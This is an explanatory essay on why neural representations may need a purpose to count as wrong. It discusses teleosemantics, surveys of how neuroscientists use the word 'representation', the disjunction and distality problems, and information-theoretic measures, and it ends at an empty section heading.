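# Why neural representations need a purpose to be wrong: misrepresentation and misdirected behaviour

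## Neural representations and the ways they can go wrong

A neural representation is a state of the nervous system that stands for something, accurately or inaccurately. Neuroscientists describe activity in the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the human brain, as representing faces, and the firing of "place cells" in a rat's hippocampus as representing the rat's location. When the brain represents the world wrongly, as in illusions, hallucinations and false beliefs, philosophers call this misrepresentation. Many philosophers of mind hold that a brain state can be wrong only by some standard, and that the standard comes from the purpose of the state or of the system that uses it. Such accounts are called "teleological", from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, credits the philosopher Ruth Millikan with the first full formulation, in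 1984. More recently, the idea has entered discussions of method within neuroscience.

### The state, its content and its accuracy conditions

A street map is an everyday comparison. The map itself is made of paper and ink and has a particular size. It might show the station north of the river. For the map to be right, the station must really be north of the river.

A neural representation is a brain state, such as a pattern of firing across a group of neurons. Philosophers call this state the vehicle. Its content is what it represents, for example that prey is to the left. Its accuracy conditions are how the world must be for it to be correct. In this example, prey must be present and to the left. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, describes such conditions as dividing all the ways the world could be into those that would make the representation true and those that would not. For example, the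 thought that Elvis Presley once visited Paris is true if he went there and false otherwise.

A map's physical condition does not determine whether it is accurate. If a town moves its station from the north bank to the south bank, a map showing the station on the north bank becomes inaccurate even though the map itself has not changed. The same is true of neural states. Even a precise recording of the firing cannot show by itself whether the state is accurate, because accuracy also depends on the state's content and on the world.

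A neural representation differs from a map in how it comes to represent something. A cartographer decided which town the map represents, and travellers read it by learned conventions. No one assigned a place to the firing pattern in the rat's hippocampus, so whatever makes it represent one place rather than another must lie in natural facts about the rat and its surroundings. Philosophers disagree about which facts those are.

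Neuroscientists could in principle do without content and trace causes from the sense organs to the muscles. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, grants that such a wiring diagram would give a complete causal account, but holds that content also explains how the system connects with the things around it, and so how its internal organisation performs a task in that environment. Contents have conditions that the world may fail to meet, so a researcher who labels the parts of the diagram with contents can use the labels to explain failures as well as successes.

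### What experiments usually show

Most evidence for a neural representation begins with a statistical link between brain activity and some feature of the world. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) sort the evidence into four kinds, using an imagined experiment in which researchers record a neural response while a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. The response is sensitive to ripeness if researchers can infer ripeness from it. It is specific if it varies mostly when ripeness varies, and invariant if it stays the same when other features change, such as the colour of the packaging. It is functional if later processing uses it, here in the decision to eat.

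Pohl and colleagues define the first of these, sensitivity, using information, which is the statistical dependence between two variables, measured in bits. Sensitivity is I(s;r)/H(s), where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature s, and I(s;r) is the amount of that uncertainty which the neural response r removes. If half the apples are ripe, the uncertainty is one bit. A response that always matched ripeness would remove all of it and score 1. A response that matched for nine apples in ten, equally often for ripe and unripe ones, would remove about 0.53 bits and score 0.53. The score measures only how closely the response matches ripeness, so something more is needed to justify the natural description of the tenth response as a mistake.

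### Four criteria, later three

Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) proposed four criteria for saying that some neural activity N represents a feature F. Their preprint, *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, brings the philosophical literature to neuroscientists.

The first criterion is correspondence, which means that N must correlate with F. The second is that this correspondence must help cause behaviour related to F. Researchers can test this by destroying the neurons, stimulating them electrically or switching them on or off with light. Baker and colleagues think most experiments in systems neuroscience do not establish this causal role. The third is that N's role must be exclusive. If two groups of neurons run in parallel and either is enough to drive the behaviour, neither can count as *the* representation of F. N might also be only a relay, or part of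 a larger representation. A researcher therefore needs a hypothesis about the whole mechanism that shows what N in particular contributes.

The fourth criterion is teleology, which requires a representation to serve some purpose. The argument for it rests on mistakes and illusions. In the preprint's account of misrepresentation, the usual correspondence between N and F breaks down, but the rest of the brain still uses N in the normal way, causing inappropriate behaviour. Someone who knew only the correlation and the causal role could report that N had occurred without F and that a certain movement followed. Calling this an error requires the further claim that N ought to have corresponded with F, which the first three criteria do not support. Baker and colleagues base that claim on what N and its mechanism are for, whether past selection or the organism's present goals determine this. They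 compare N with a map, whose accuracy conditions bear on how well it can serve its user's aims.

By October 2021 the list had shrunk to three aspects, which Baker (2021) named in a seminar, *A Philosophical Understanding of Representations for Neuroscience*, as correspondence, functional role and teleology. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022) kept three in the journal version, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*. They require that a representation correlate with its content and have a characteristic effect on behaviour, and that the behaviour, "and thus the representation", serve a goal or purpose. The list no longer includes an exclusive role as a separate item. This doesn't weaken the appeal to error, because a brain with two redundant circuits for locating prey could still locate it wrongly.

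It is doubtful that working neuroscientists share this conception. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* reports that all but one of the researchers who replied agreed that a neural representation needs a neural component and an environmental one, but there were about as many definitions as replies. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 researchers, mainly neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. The great majority in all three fields said that cognition involves representations. The survey also described a brain area that responds to faces but had once responded to a house. Here, however, neuroscientists and psychologists were on average unwilling to say that the area had misrepresented anything, and philosophers were less unwilling. Favela and Machery suspect that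 the scientists' concept may be too imprecise to separate representations from natural signs such as smoke, which carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it.

A single stray response is a weak example of error, and respondents may have taken it for noise. Even so, the result is evidence that the teleological criterion does not describe how neuroscientists use the word "representation". Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, accepts that if science has no interest in content that could be erroneous, it would do best to drop talk of representation. Baker would rather reform the usage and keep the word for cases where evidence or shared assumptions support a richer notion than causal role. On this reading, neuroscientists commit to the criterion when they set out to explain illusions and mistakes as well as successes.

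### Four faults behind a missed cup

Behaviour is misdirected when it misses its goal because it goes to the wrong thing or place, or comes at the wrong time. At least four different faults can cause this, so an observer cannot infer a misrepresentation from misdirected behaviour alone. Any of these faults can affect a person reaching for a cup in a café.

Suppose first that part of the café wall is a mirror and the person has not noticed. The person sees a cup that seems to stand beyond the glass, reaches for it and hits the mirror. The eyes, brain and arm all work normally, but the representation is inaccurate because the cup is not where the visual state places it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields think about representation, suggests a way to trace such errors. When a hand grasps at empty air, one looks for an internal state that affected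 behaviour as if an object were there, so that the movement would have been appropriate if there had been one.

Even when the cup is in plain view and the visual state places it correctly, a muscle twitch can make the hand land to one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that we evaluate perceptions as veridical or illusory, and motor instructions as correctly or incorrectly executed. Here the perception is veridical, but the instruction to move the hand to the cup is executed incorrectly. The instruction isn't false either, because its content is a movement to bring about, not a description of the café.

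In the third case, the person sees the cup correctly and reaches for it smoothly, but a passer-by jolts the table just before the fingers close. The hand arrives exactly where the cup was, so the reach fails through bad luck. The visual state may be inaccurate for a fraction of a second after the jolt, still placing the cup in its old position, but it was accurate when it started the reach.

Finally, a stroke may have damaged the mechanism itself by destroying part of the person's visual cortex. The person sees nothing in the left half of the visual field, where the cup stands, and gropes for it on the right. The brain need not be misrepresenting the cup, because it may not be representing the cup at all. The damaged tissue still has a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes a pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin because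 of internal damage, although secreting melatonin remains its function.

Damage and inaccuracy can occur separately. The mirror causes a false perception in a healthy visual system, while a stroke may cause false perceptions, clumsy movements or, on a given occasion, no error at all. The four cases look much the same to someone who sees only the hand close on nothing, but they call for different remedies, since pointing out the mirror won't stop a twitch and practice won't help with passers-by. Misrepresentation can also occur without misdirected behaviour. In an example from *What does it mean to represent?* (2022), an opinion paper that finds teleological accounts unsatisfactory, the sight of a rope triggers a person's representation of a snake. If the person glances at the rope and walks on as before, the representation is false but the behaviour is not misdirected.

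Some cases are hard to classify. *Use and usability*, a review by Baker and colleagues, considers a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, and who at first reaches to the left for an object on the right. One can say that the visual system misrepresents where the object is, but the person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. The review therefore also describes the case as misuse, in which the information is good but wrongly connected to reaching, and it counts misuse as a further kind of misrepresentation. Which description fits depends on what the visual state represents. If it represents the object as being on the left, it is inaccurate. If it represents whatever position now produces it, it is accurate, and the error lies in how it guides reaching.

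### Waiting for a bus that no longer comes

Misrepresentation can also explain behaviour that would otherwise look senseless. *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology* (Bielecka and Marcinów, 2017) describes someone waiting for a bus to the city centre at a stop it no longer serves. Given the facts about the route, this is irrational, because no bus will come. Once we learn that the person is mistaken about the schedule, the waiting becomes reasonable, and we can attribute it to one local error rather than a general failure of reason. The false belief causes the waiting and, from the person's point of view, justifies it.

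If this explanation is right, the person will probably also look up at the sound of an engine, and will leave on hearing that the route has changed. Someone who had only sat down to rest would do neither. The waiting alone does not show that the person's belief is false. Someone at a stop still in service, whose bus has broken down two streets away, waits in the same way but has a true belief about the schedule and is simply unlucky.

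For the explanation to work, the belief must keep its content when the world no longer matches it. It must still be a belief that the bus stops here, and it must count as false because no bus does. It seems easy to tell what a person at a bus stop believes, because we can ask what they are waiting for. Bielecka and Marcinów want to extend explanations of this form to animals with delusions or compulsions. Neither animals nor groups of neurons can tell us what they believe, so something other than testimony must determine what their states represent.

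## The argument from error to purpose

Pressing on a closed eye can produce a phosphene, a patch of light seen where there is none. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa point out in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that phosphenes show that cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists still describe the cells as representing light and not pressure, because only the response to light is part of the cells' function in vision.

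A phosphene looks like a plain case of error. The argument that such errors presuppose a purpose has four premises:

1. Neural representations can be inaccurate.
2. A state can be inaccurate only if there is a standard that it can fall short of.
3. What the state correlates with and what it causes do not fix that standard.
4. Only a purpose or function does.

So neural representations with accuracy conditions have a purpose.

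Baker and colleagues base their teleological criterion on this reasoning. In their preprint, they support premise 3 with a case in which neural activity N corresponds with a feature F, but a correspondence with another feature, G, would usually have served the mechanism just as well. The correspondence and its causal role then don't explain why N is supposed to correspond with F rather than G.

The phosphene illustrates each step. The retinal cells fire as if light had arrived when none has (premise 1). This is an error only if the firing was supposed to accompany light (premise 2). But the cells respond to both light and pressure, and later stages of vision treat the signal much the same whichever caused it, so the causes and effects of the firing give no reason to think it should accompany light rather than pressure (premise 3). The cells' purpose does give a reason, because they are there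 for seeing, and pressure on the eyeball plays no part in that (premise 4).

Premise 4 is much stronger than premise 3. Ruling out correlation and causal influence leaves other candidates, such as a structural resemblance between the brain state and the world. Premise 4 holds only if these also fail or turn out to rely on a purpose. Strictly, premise 3 is part of the case for premise 4, since anyone who accepts premise 4 has already accepted premise 3. The next two sections test premises 3 and 4 in turn.

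A burst of firing caused by a thumb pressing on the eye serves no purpose. The purpose that the conclusion requires belongs to the retina, or to the kind of state that the burst is an example of.

### Signs that cannot be wrong

Premise 1 may seem obvious, given illusions and false beliefs. Many philosophers hold the stronger view that something can represent only if it could also misrepresent. Bielecka and Marcinów, for example, restrict representation to agents capable of misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the idea with Paul Grice, who distinguished two kinds of meaning in 1957.

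Grice distinguished natural meaning from non-natural meaning, and only the second leaves room for error. Certain spots naturally mean measles, so if the patient does not have measles, the spots did not mean measles. Three rings on a bus bell have the non-natural meaning that the bus is full. They can mean this even when half the seats are empty, because the conductor may have made a mistake.

If activity in the fusiform face area meant a face only in the way that spots mean measles, then activity in response to a house would not mean a face on that occasion, and there would be no mistake. Premise 1 therefore implies that at least some neural states have non-natural meaning, like the bus bell. But Grice's explanation of non-natural meaning doesn't apply to them. The conductor intends the passengers to believe that the bus is full, and to believe it partly because they recognise that intention.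 Neurons have no such intentions, so the standard for whether their activity is correct must come from somewhere else. When Baker and colleagues write that "with no intention there can be no error", they are drawing on "intentionality", the technical term for the way mental states are about things. Intentionality in this sense doesn't require anyone to plan anything.

Mathematical beliefs are a hard case for the strong claim that every representation must be able to misrepresent. The belief that seven plus five is twelve represents something but could not have been false. The Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation allows such cases because it applies the requirement to "most kinds" of representational states.

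One repair is to require that the system as a whole be capable of error, rather than each belief. Someone who believes that seven plus five is twelve can use the same number concepts and the same ability to add to conclude, wrongly, that seven plus six is fourteen. Another repair is to require only that the belief have accuracy conditions, even if every possible situation meets them. This is simpler, but it weakens the link with error. An imaginary creature that could believe only necessary truths would have representations but could never be wrong, so the argument from error would give no reason to credit it with purposes.

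Neuroscientists do not study such creatures. A place cell's activity is about where the rat is, and the rat could have been elsewhere. For states like these, premise 1 requires only that error is possible, even if the animal has never made one. A toad might catch prey all its life without a false alarm, but a decoy could still fool it.

### Whether scientists ascribe error to the brain

If premise 1 were part of what neuroscientists mean by "representation", they should be willing to say that brain activity sometimes misrepresents. Favela and Machery tested this in their survey, which they advertised on blogs and mailing lists and in 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked. They analysed completed surveys from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, after excluding, among others, anyone who could not say at the end what the survey had been about. Most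 of the scientists worked in the United States.

Respondents read about four invented experiments, in random order, each with pictures and a graph of the brain's response. They then rated six descriptions of that response from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). In three descriptions, the response stands for something: it represents the stimulus, is about it, or identifies it. In two purely causal descriptions, the brain responds to the stimulus or processes it. In the sixth, the response carries information about the stimulus.

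In three of the studies, Favela and Machery gave different respondents different versions of the experiment. Scientists' answers changed little depending on whether the response came from one neuron or a whole brain area. Psychologists were more willing to speak of representation when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but for neuroscientists the effect was too small to be statistically reliable. Telling people that the area fed into a wider network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on their use of "represents". Overall, scientists accepted the causal descriptions, while their ratings for representation clustered around "neither agree nor disagree" rather than splitting into two opposed camps.

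The remaining study concerned a face area that responded once to a house. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would on average at least "somewhat agree" that this was a misrepresentation, but the averages for neuroscientists and for psychologists both fell on the disagreeing side of the midpoint. For each group, the chance of an average that far from the midpoint would have been below one in a thousand if the true average were neutral. Scientists and philosophers differed little, as discipline accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers. In *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, Favela and Machery describe all three groups as reluctant to call the response a misrepresentation.

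The reluctance has several possible explanations that don't require scientists to reject premise 1. A reader commenting on the précis suggested that scientists may want to know much more about what the brain is doing before they say it has made a mistake. One of the two authors replied that the data could not exclude this. The author's only reason for doubting it was that the area is well known for its role in face processing, and reacting to a house did not seem to be what it "should be doing". The author therefore appealed to what the area is for to explain why the response might count as an error, as the argument predicts.

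The single stray response was also a weak example, because respondents had no reason to think the rest of the brain used it as if a face were present. A better test would describe someone who glances at a house, reports seeing a face and then looks for the person.

Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, calls the possibility of error "the mark of intentionality" and reads the results as showing that scientists mostly have causal relations in mind. Baker's main suggestion concerns the study of the wider network, which tested causal-role function, or what a part contributes to the activity of a larger system. A teleological function is what the part is there for. The sound of a heartbeat has a causal role in a doctor's diagnosis, but hearts are not there to make sounds. Readers may confuse the two, especially when a network is large and well studied, because they will assume it mattered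 in evolution. Baker therefore imagines two further studies, one about activity in a small process found in a single species and the other about activity in a large and ancient process. A difference between their results would suggest that survival and reproduction affect how scientists use "representation", and neither study would need to mention mistakes.

In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery doubt that mentioning evolutionary selection in the descriptions would have mattered, though they grant that this is an empirical question. They also hold that we should not take neuroscientists literally when they ascribe content to brain states. This would weaken the argument's force against scientists, because someone who calls a response a representation only as a manner of speaking need not defend a standard for it. But the survey didn't settle whether scientists speak that way. It also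 didn't test teleological function, so the lack of an effect in the network study is no evidence that scientists are indifferent to purposes.

Andrew Richmond (2023), in a published commentary on the survey, doubts its method more generally. The respondents had to sort brain activity into representations and everything else, but a scientific concept can be useful without sorting anything. Engineers model traffic as a fluid, and a survey asking them whether traffic is a fluid would not show why the idea is useful to them. By the same reasoning, a study of premise 1 might examine what researchers can predict or explain by describing a response as an error. Richmond adds that scientists may be wary when philosophers are asking the questions.

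Even a perfect survey would only provide evidence about how neuroscientists use the word "representation". It could show that they do not require representations to be fallible, but not that brain states are never inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a related point about teleological theories. Their proponents usually offer them as accounts of what representation really is, and people who can recognise mental states are not thereby experts on what representation is, just as people who can recognise water do not thereby know its chemistry.

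The survey raises the possibility that "neural representation" has two meanings. Middlebrooks (2025) hosted a discussion between Favela, Machery and three of their critics, titled *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* One of the critics, the neuroscientist John Krakauer, argued that his colleagues have long used "representation" for activity that correlates with a stimulus, and that this has nothing to do with the mental representations that diseases such as Alzheimer's destroy. He was willing to use a different name for each. The philosopher Rosa Cao would let neuroscientists keep their usage as long as nobody presents an account of one as an explanation of the other.

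If Krakauer and Cao are right, premise 1 is false of much that neuroscientists call representation, and the argument does not apply there. It does apply to states that can be accurate or inaccurate. Premise 1 is true of those states almost by definition, so the substantive question is which brain states they are. Favela and Machery have since suggested that a loose concept of representation may be useful, as "gene" has been in biology, because it helps researchers in different fields communicate. In *Where did real representations go*, Krakauer calls this a "sad fate" for such a deep concept. The argument cannot reach a conclusion about purpose from a concept too loose to distinguish signs from representations, though such a concept may well help researchers communicate.

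### A standard without an ought

Premise 2 distinguishes being wrong from merely being different. The cracks in a plaster ceiling might happen to match the streets of a small town, except for one missing street. The ceiling is not wrong about that street, because nothing makes the cracks a plan of that town. The cracks also differ from the streets of every other town on earth, and there is no more reason to call one of these mismatches a mistake than another. A printed plan of the town with exactly the same lines would be inaccurate, because it has accuracy conditions and the missing street violates them.

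Philosophers often call such a standard a norm. Prescriptive norms imply that someone ought to do something, as when the law requires cyclists to stop at a red light. Norms can also be merely descriptive, like the statistical norm of average height, which a tall person departs from without doing anything wrong.

Teleosemanticists usually say that functions, and the standards of accuracy that depend on them, are descriptive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, saying that a part has a function allows that it may malfunction, but implies nothing about what ought to happen without a further premise. For example, malaria parasites have proteins for getting into red blood cells. If an antibody blocks these proteins, they fail to perform their function, but no one infers that they ought to have succeeded.

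This choice has a theoretical reason. Teleosemanticists want to explain content using only facts that the natural sciences could recognise, such as facts about past selection. David Hume warned against deriving statements about what ought to be from statements about what is. If accuracy were a prescriptive norm, deriving it from past selection would seem to go against this warning.

Critics can object that what teleosemanticists call a "norm" is not really normative, because it leaves out what makes an error matter. Someone who learns that the bus no longer stops here ought to give up the belief that it does, and we may criticise a person who clings to it. But on the critics' view, a fact about what a mechanism's ancestors did gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

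The usual reply is that the argument needs only the possibility of failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it is unclear what genuine normativity would require, and that some writers prefer to reserve the word "normativity" for prescriptions. The "ought" in the bus example can come from the person's desire to reach the city centre, since the false belief will keep them waiting. Similarly, a mechanic who finds worn brake pads can conclude that the driver ought to replace them only by assuming that the driver wants to be able to stop.

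This reply is convincing for states such as the firing of retinal cells. The phosphene is an error even though nobody thinks the retina ought to have ignored the thumb. It is less clear that the reply works for beliefs, since some philosophers think people ought to believe only what is true, whatever else they want. But even if these philosophers are right, that norm could apply to the believer without giving the belief its accuracy conditions.

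However, the reply weakens premise 2. If a standard is only a condition that a state may fail to meet, the premise adds little to the definition of inaccuracy and leaves open whether something other than a purpose could supply the condition. If a standard is something that the state is *for* meeting, a purpose follows, but only because the premise already assumes it. The argument is fairer on the first, weaker reading. Premise 2 is then hard to deny, and the argument depends almost entirely on premise 4.

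### Three conclusions of different strength

Even if all four premises are true, "neural representations have a purpose" can mean several things. The weakest is a claim about researchers, who must assume that a brain state has a purpose when they say it is in error. Baker and colleagues find such assumptions throughout neuroscience and ask those who study representation to "openly embrace the teleology their claims depend on". Researchers who study the worm *C. elegans* look for neural representations of chemical gradients because those gradients matter to the worm's survival. The assumption is harmless there, since few would dispute what the worm needs. It is less harmless for the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Some researchers think this area is for encoding scenes with as few active cells as possible, perhaps to save energy. Others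 think it is for supporting object recognition or for establishing how certain the brain can be. They could therefore disagree about whether a given response was a failure, even if they had identical recordings.

This claim could be true even if nothing in the brain had a purpose, in which case talk of error would rest on a false assumption. It also applies only to people who speak of error and mean it literally, and the survey suggests that many neuroscientists may not.

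A stronger claim, about the brain itself, is that a state is not a representation if it has no purpose and belongs to no system that has one. This answers what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the representational status question, which asks why a state has any content at all. *Situated Neural Representations* (2022) takes a similar position, defining a structural representation, roughly an internal model, as a system that has the *function* of possessing four features. The system should partly share the structure of its target, respond to signals from the target, be able to guide behaviour towards it, and be able to go on doing so when those signals stop. Because the definition requires the function of having these features, a damaged system that has lost one of them may still be a representation. The definition does not by itself specify the representation's content, which *Situated Neural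 Representations*, following the philosopher William Ramsey, treats as a further problem.

The strongest claim is that a neural state's purpose determines what it represents. Many animals flee from a dark shape that grows rapidly in their field of view. Someone could agree that the neurons behind this response are for escaping predators and still doubt whether they represent danger or only a growing dark shape. The answer affects what counts as an error, because when a dark balloon drifts towards the animal, the neural state is inaccurate if it represents danger but accurate if it represents a growing dark shape.

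Whether the argument supports the strongest claim depends on what "fix" means in premises 3 and 4. If a purpose fixes the standard by itself, it also fixes the accuracy conditions and therefore the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar connection, since a theory allows for error by specifying what the state represents. But a purpose might be necessary for a standard to exist without being enough to determine which standard applies. A town plan is a plan only because people use it to find their way, but it shows the station in the same place to a walker and a driver who use it for different purposes, because the layout of its lines also helps determine what it shows. Similarly, a neural state's content might depend on both its purpose and what it correlates with, and many teleosemantic theories combine the two. The existence of errors doesn't settle which of these options is right.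 To establish that the balloon has fooled the animal, one would also have to show that the purpose of its neurons makes them represent danger rather than a growing dark shape.

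## Why correlation and causal influence leave no room for error

According to premise 3, neither what a brain state correlates with nor what it causes determines when the state is wrong. The simplest theory that would refute this premise is the crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. In the version discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if every R is caused by the presence of an F.

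### A fox taken for a cat

The Encyclopedia tests this theory on Joan, who believes that there is a cat in front of her. Cats usually cause this type of belief in Joan, but this time a small fox caused it. We would say that her belief is about cats and is false. The crude causal theory rules this out, because on that theory a belief can represent cats only if nothing but cats ever causes it. Since both cats and small foxes cause this type of belief in Joan, the theory implies that her belief represents something that is either a cat or a small fox, which makes it true.

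Any other mistake would disappear in the same way. If Joan later took a rolled-up jumper for a cat, the belief would turn out to have meant "a cat, a small fox or a rolled-up jumper". The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement that joins its parts with "or".

Banning such lists from the content of mental states would not help, because some states do have several things in their content. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, give an example from colour vision. The eye has three types of cone cell, and each adds up the light it receives over a broad range of wavelengths, so two surfaces can reflect different mixtures of light and affect the cones in exactly the same way. If colours are ways of reflecting light, a visual state that both surfaces produce seems to represent one colour or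 the other, and it is accurate in both cases. A theory of content has to treat the fox as a source of error and the second surface as part of the content, although each is just another cause of a mental state.

A thought can also be caused by something it isn't about without being mistaken. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, someone asks what kind of animal is named Fido, and the listener thinks of dogs. The question caused the thought, but the listener isn't wrong to think of dogs rather than the question. A theory could therefore allow for false beliefs and still be wrong about which causes determine what a thought is about.

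Requiring only that cats *usually* cause the belief raises two problems. The first is that any threshold seems arbitrary; Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, see no principled reason to choose 95 per cent over 94.9. The second, more serious problem is that a disjunction is always at least as probable as either of its parts. If cats cause 95 of Joan's beliefs and small foxes cause the other 5, the probability that a cat is present, given the belief, is 0.95, and the probability that a cat or a small fox is present is 1. So "cat or small fox" meets any threshold that "cat" meets.

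### Why a state cannot indicate what is not so

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from a stricter relation, indication. A state R indicates a condition C if and only if C obtains and the probability of C, given R, is one. The probability has to be one only under certain background conditions, which Dretske called channel conditions. For example, while the wiring of a car's fuel gauge is sound, a needle at "full" indicates a full tank. If a wire breaks and the needle sticks at "full" while the tank runs dry, it does not indicate a full tank, because the tank is not full.

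By definition, nothing can indicate what is not so. Misrepresentation clearly does happen, so Dretske concluded that representing must be more than indicating. Drivers call the stuck gauge wrong because it is there to show them the fuel level.

In a 1981 book, Dretske tried to make room for error by separating the period in which someone learns a concept from the time afterwards. While Joan is learning about cats, only cats produce a particular mental state in her, and this fixes the state's content as "cat". If a small fox produces the state later, it misrepresents the fox as a cat. Artiga and Sebastián think the difficulty reappears within the learning period. Even if no fox ever entered the house where Joan learned about cats, a small fox on the windowsill would have produced the same state, so the state was already tied to "cat or small fox" as closely as to "cat". One could reply that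 the lessons were for teaching Joan about cats, but this appeals to a purpose. Dretske himself later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

### Faces, electrical outlets and bits

Neuroscientists don't usually expect a neural response to make anything certain. They measure how far it reduces uncertainty. The uncertainty about a feature s is its entropy,

H(s) = −Σ p(sᵢ) log₂ p(sᵢ),

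where the sum runs over the values that the feature can take. The information that a response r carries about the feature, also called mutual information, is

I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r),

where H(s|r) is the average uncertainty about the feature that remains for someone who knows the response.

Pohl and colleagues define sensitivity as I(s;r)/H(s) and specificity as I(s;r)/H(r), where H(r) is the entropy of the response. Invariance to another feature n is 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), which equals 1 if the response does not depend on n when s is fixed. Functionality has no formula of this kind because it concerns what the response causes, which statistical dependence alone cannot establish.

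Suppose an experimenter shows someone 100 objects, of which 25 are faces, 25 are electrical outlets and 50 are other things. One of the person's brain cells fires in response to every face and outlet, and to nothing else. People often see faces in outlets, so we might say that the cell represents faces and is wrong about the outlets.

Half of the objects are a face or an outlet, so the uncertainty about that feature is 1 bit. Knowing whether the cell fires removes all of it. Only a quarter of the objects are faces, so the uncertainty about whether an object is a face is 0.81 bits. If the cell is silent, the object is not a face, and no uncertainty remains. If the cell fires, a face and an outlet are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. The cell fires half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and the cell carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about faces.

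| | "Face" | "Face or outlet" |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the feature | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Information the cell carries | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Sensitivity | 0.38 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.31 | 1 |
| Responses that would be errors | 25 | 0 |

The cell also scores higher on invariance if the feature is "face or outlet" than if it is "face". If the feature is "face", the cell's invariance to whether an object is an outlet is 0, because this alone determines whether the cell fires at any of the 75 objects that are not faces. If the feature is "face or outlet", that feature explains all the variation in the cell's firing. Every response to an outlet lowers the scores for "face", and adding outlets to the content removes the loss, so information alone favours the content on which the cell never errs.

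Pohl and colleagues do not offer these scores as a theory of what representation is, and they do not expect perfect sensitivity, because they accept that representations can be inaccurate. They give the example of people who know little about trees and often represent a tree as a beech when it isn't one. They suggest that this representation might still be more sensitive to tree species than to any other feature. But if these people take every tree with smooth grey bark for a beech, the representation will be more sensitive to the bark than to the species. If we then took the feature with the highest score to be what is represented, their mistakes would count as correct representations of the bark.

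### Looking for the strongest link

Some purely statistical theories do allow for error. In *A statistical referential theory of content* (2001), Usher proposed that a concept represents the kind of object most likely to cause it. More exactly, the object must make the state more probable than any other object does, and the state must make the object more probable than any other state does.

Suppose the cell fires to all 25 faces but to only 15 of the 25 outlets. The probability that it fires is 1 given a face, 0.6 given an outlet, and 0.8 given a face or an outlet. The probability given a list is an average over its members, so it can't exceed the highest probability given any one of them. As long as no other state is a better sign of faces, Usher's theory implies that the cell represents faces and that its 15 responses to outlets are errors. Sensitivity is still higher for "face or outlet"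 than for "face", at about 0.61 compared with 0.53. So two reasonable measures of dependence, applied to the same recordings, give different answers about whether the cell has made any mistakes, and the recordings don't determine which measure to use.

Usher's rule can also create errors where there seem to be none. If the cell fires more reliably to faces seen from the front than to profiles, the rule assigns it the content "face seen from the front" rather than "face", so every response to a profile counts as an error. Robert Rupert's similar theory limits the candidate contents to natural kinds, which may exclude some contents of this sort.

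Artiga and Sebastián object that such theories cannot account for very frequent mistakes. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. Suppose there are 40 bees and 60 droneflies, and each insect has a 60 per cent chance of triggering a predator's avoidance. On average, 24 of the responses will be to bees and 36 to flies. The predator's internal state still seems to represent bees, but Usher's theory doesn't imply that it does, because bees are no more likely than flies to trigger it. If bees evolved to look a little less like typical bees, flies would trigger it more reliably. The theory would then imply that the state represents droneflies and is mistaken whenever a bee triggers it.

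A defender could accept this result, as Rupert seems to in a similar case about animals choosing mates. Artiga and Sebastián reply that it would then be a mystery why the predator passes up harmless food. This is a fair point, but it relies on what explains the predator's behaviour, which the probabilities alone do not include.

A theory that handles the disjunction problem may still select the wrong link in the chain of causes. This is called the distality problem, from "distal", meaning distant. A face causes activity early in the visual system, which makes the cell fire. Suppose a face produces the early activity 90 per cent of the time, and the cell fires with a probability of 0.9 if that activity occurs and 0.1 if it does not. The probability that the cell fires given a face is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is less than the 0.9 given the early activity. On Usher's rule, the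 cell would therefore represent the early activity rather than the face.

Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories that use only probabilities, two of which turned out to be equivalent, along with 240 combinations of them. Their tests were lenient, since a theory passed if it gave the right answer for even one possible set of probabilities. Theories like Usher's passed the test for disjunction but failed the one for distality. The reverse was true of a theory on which a state represents whatever is most probable given that state. On that theory, a state can represent the face rather than the early activity, but never "face" rather than "face or outlet". No theory passed both tests. Roche and Sober find one further reply somewhat promising, so they have not shown that every statistical theory must fail. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that correlations can never leave room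 for error. It is better supported if it means that the statistical theories proposed so far either count genuine errors as correct or imply that perception is about the wrong things.

In *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, Mann agrees that measures of correlation cannot distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke. But Mann denies that communication theory as a whole, which Claude Shannon founded and which includes mutual information, leaves out content. Engineers can count the errors on a telephone line, for example, by comparing the message received with the message sent. This is compatible with premise 3, because the comparison relies on a sender, a receiver and a code as well as correlations.

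### Four targets seen through prisms

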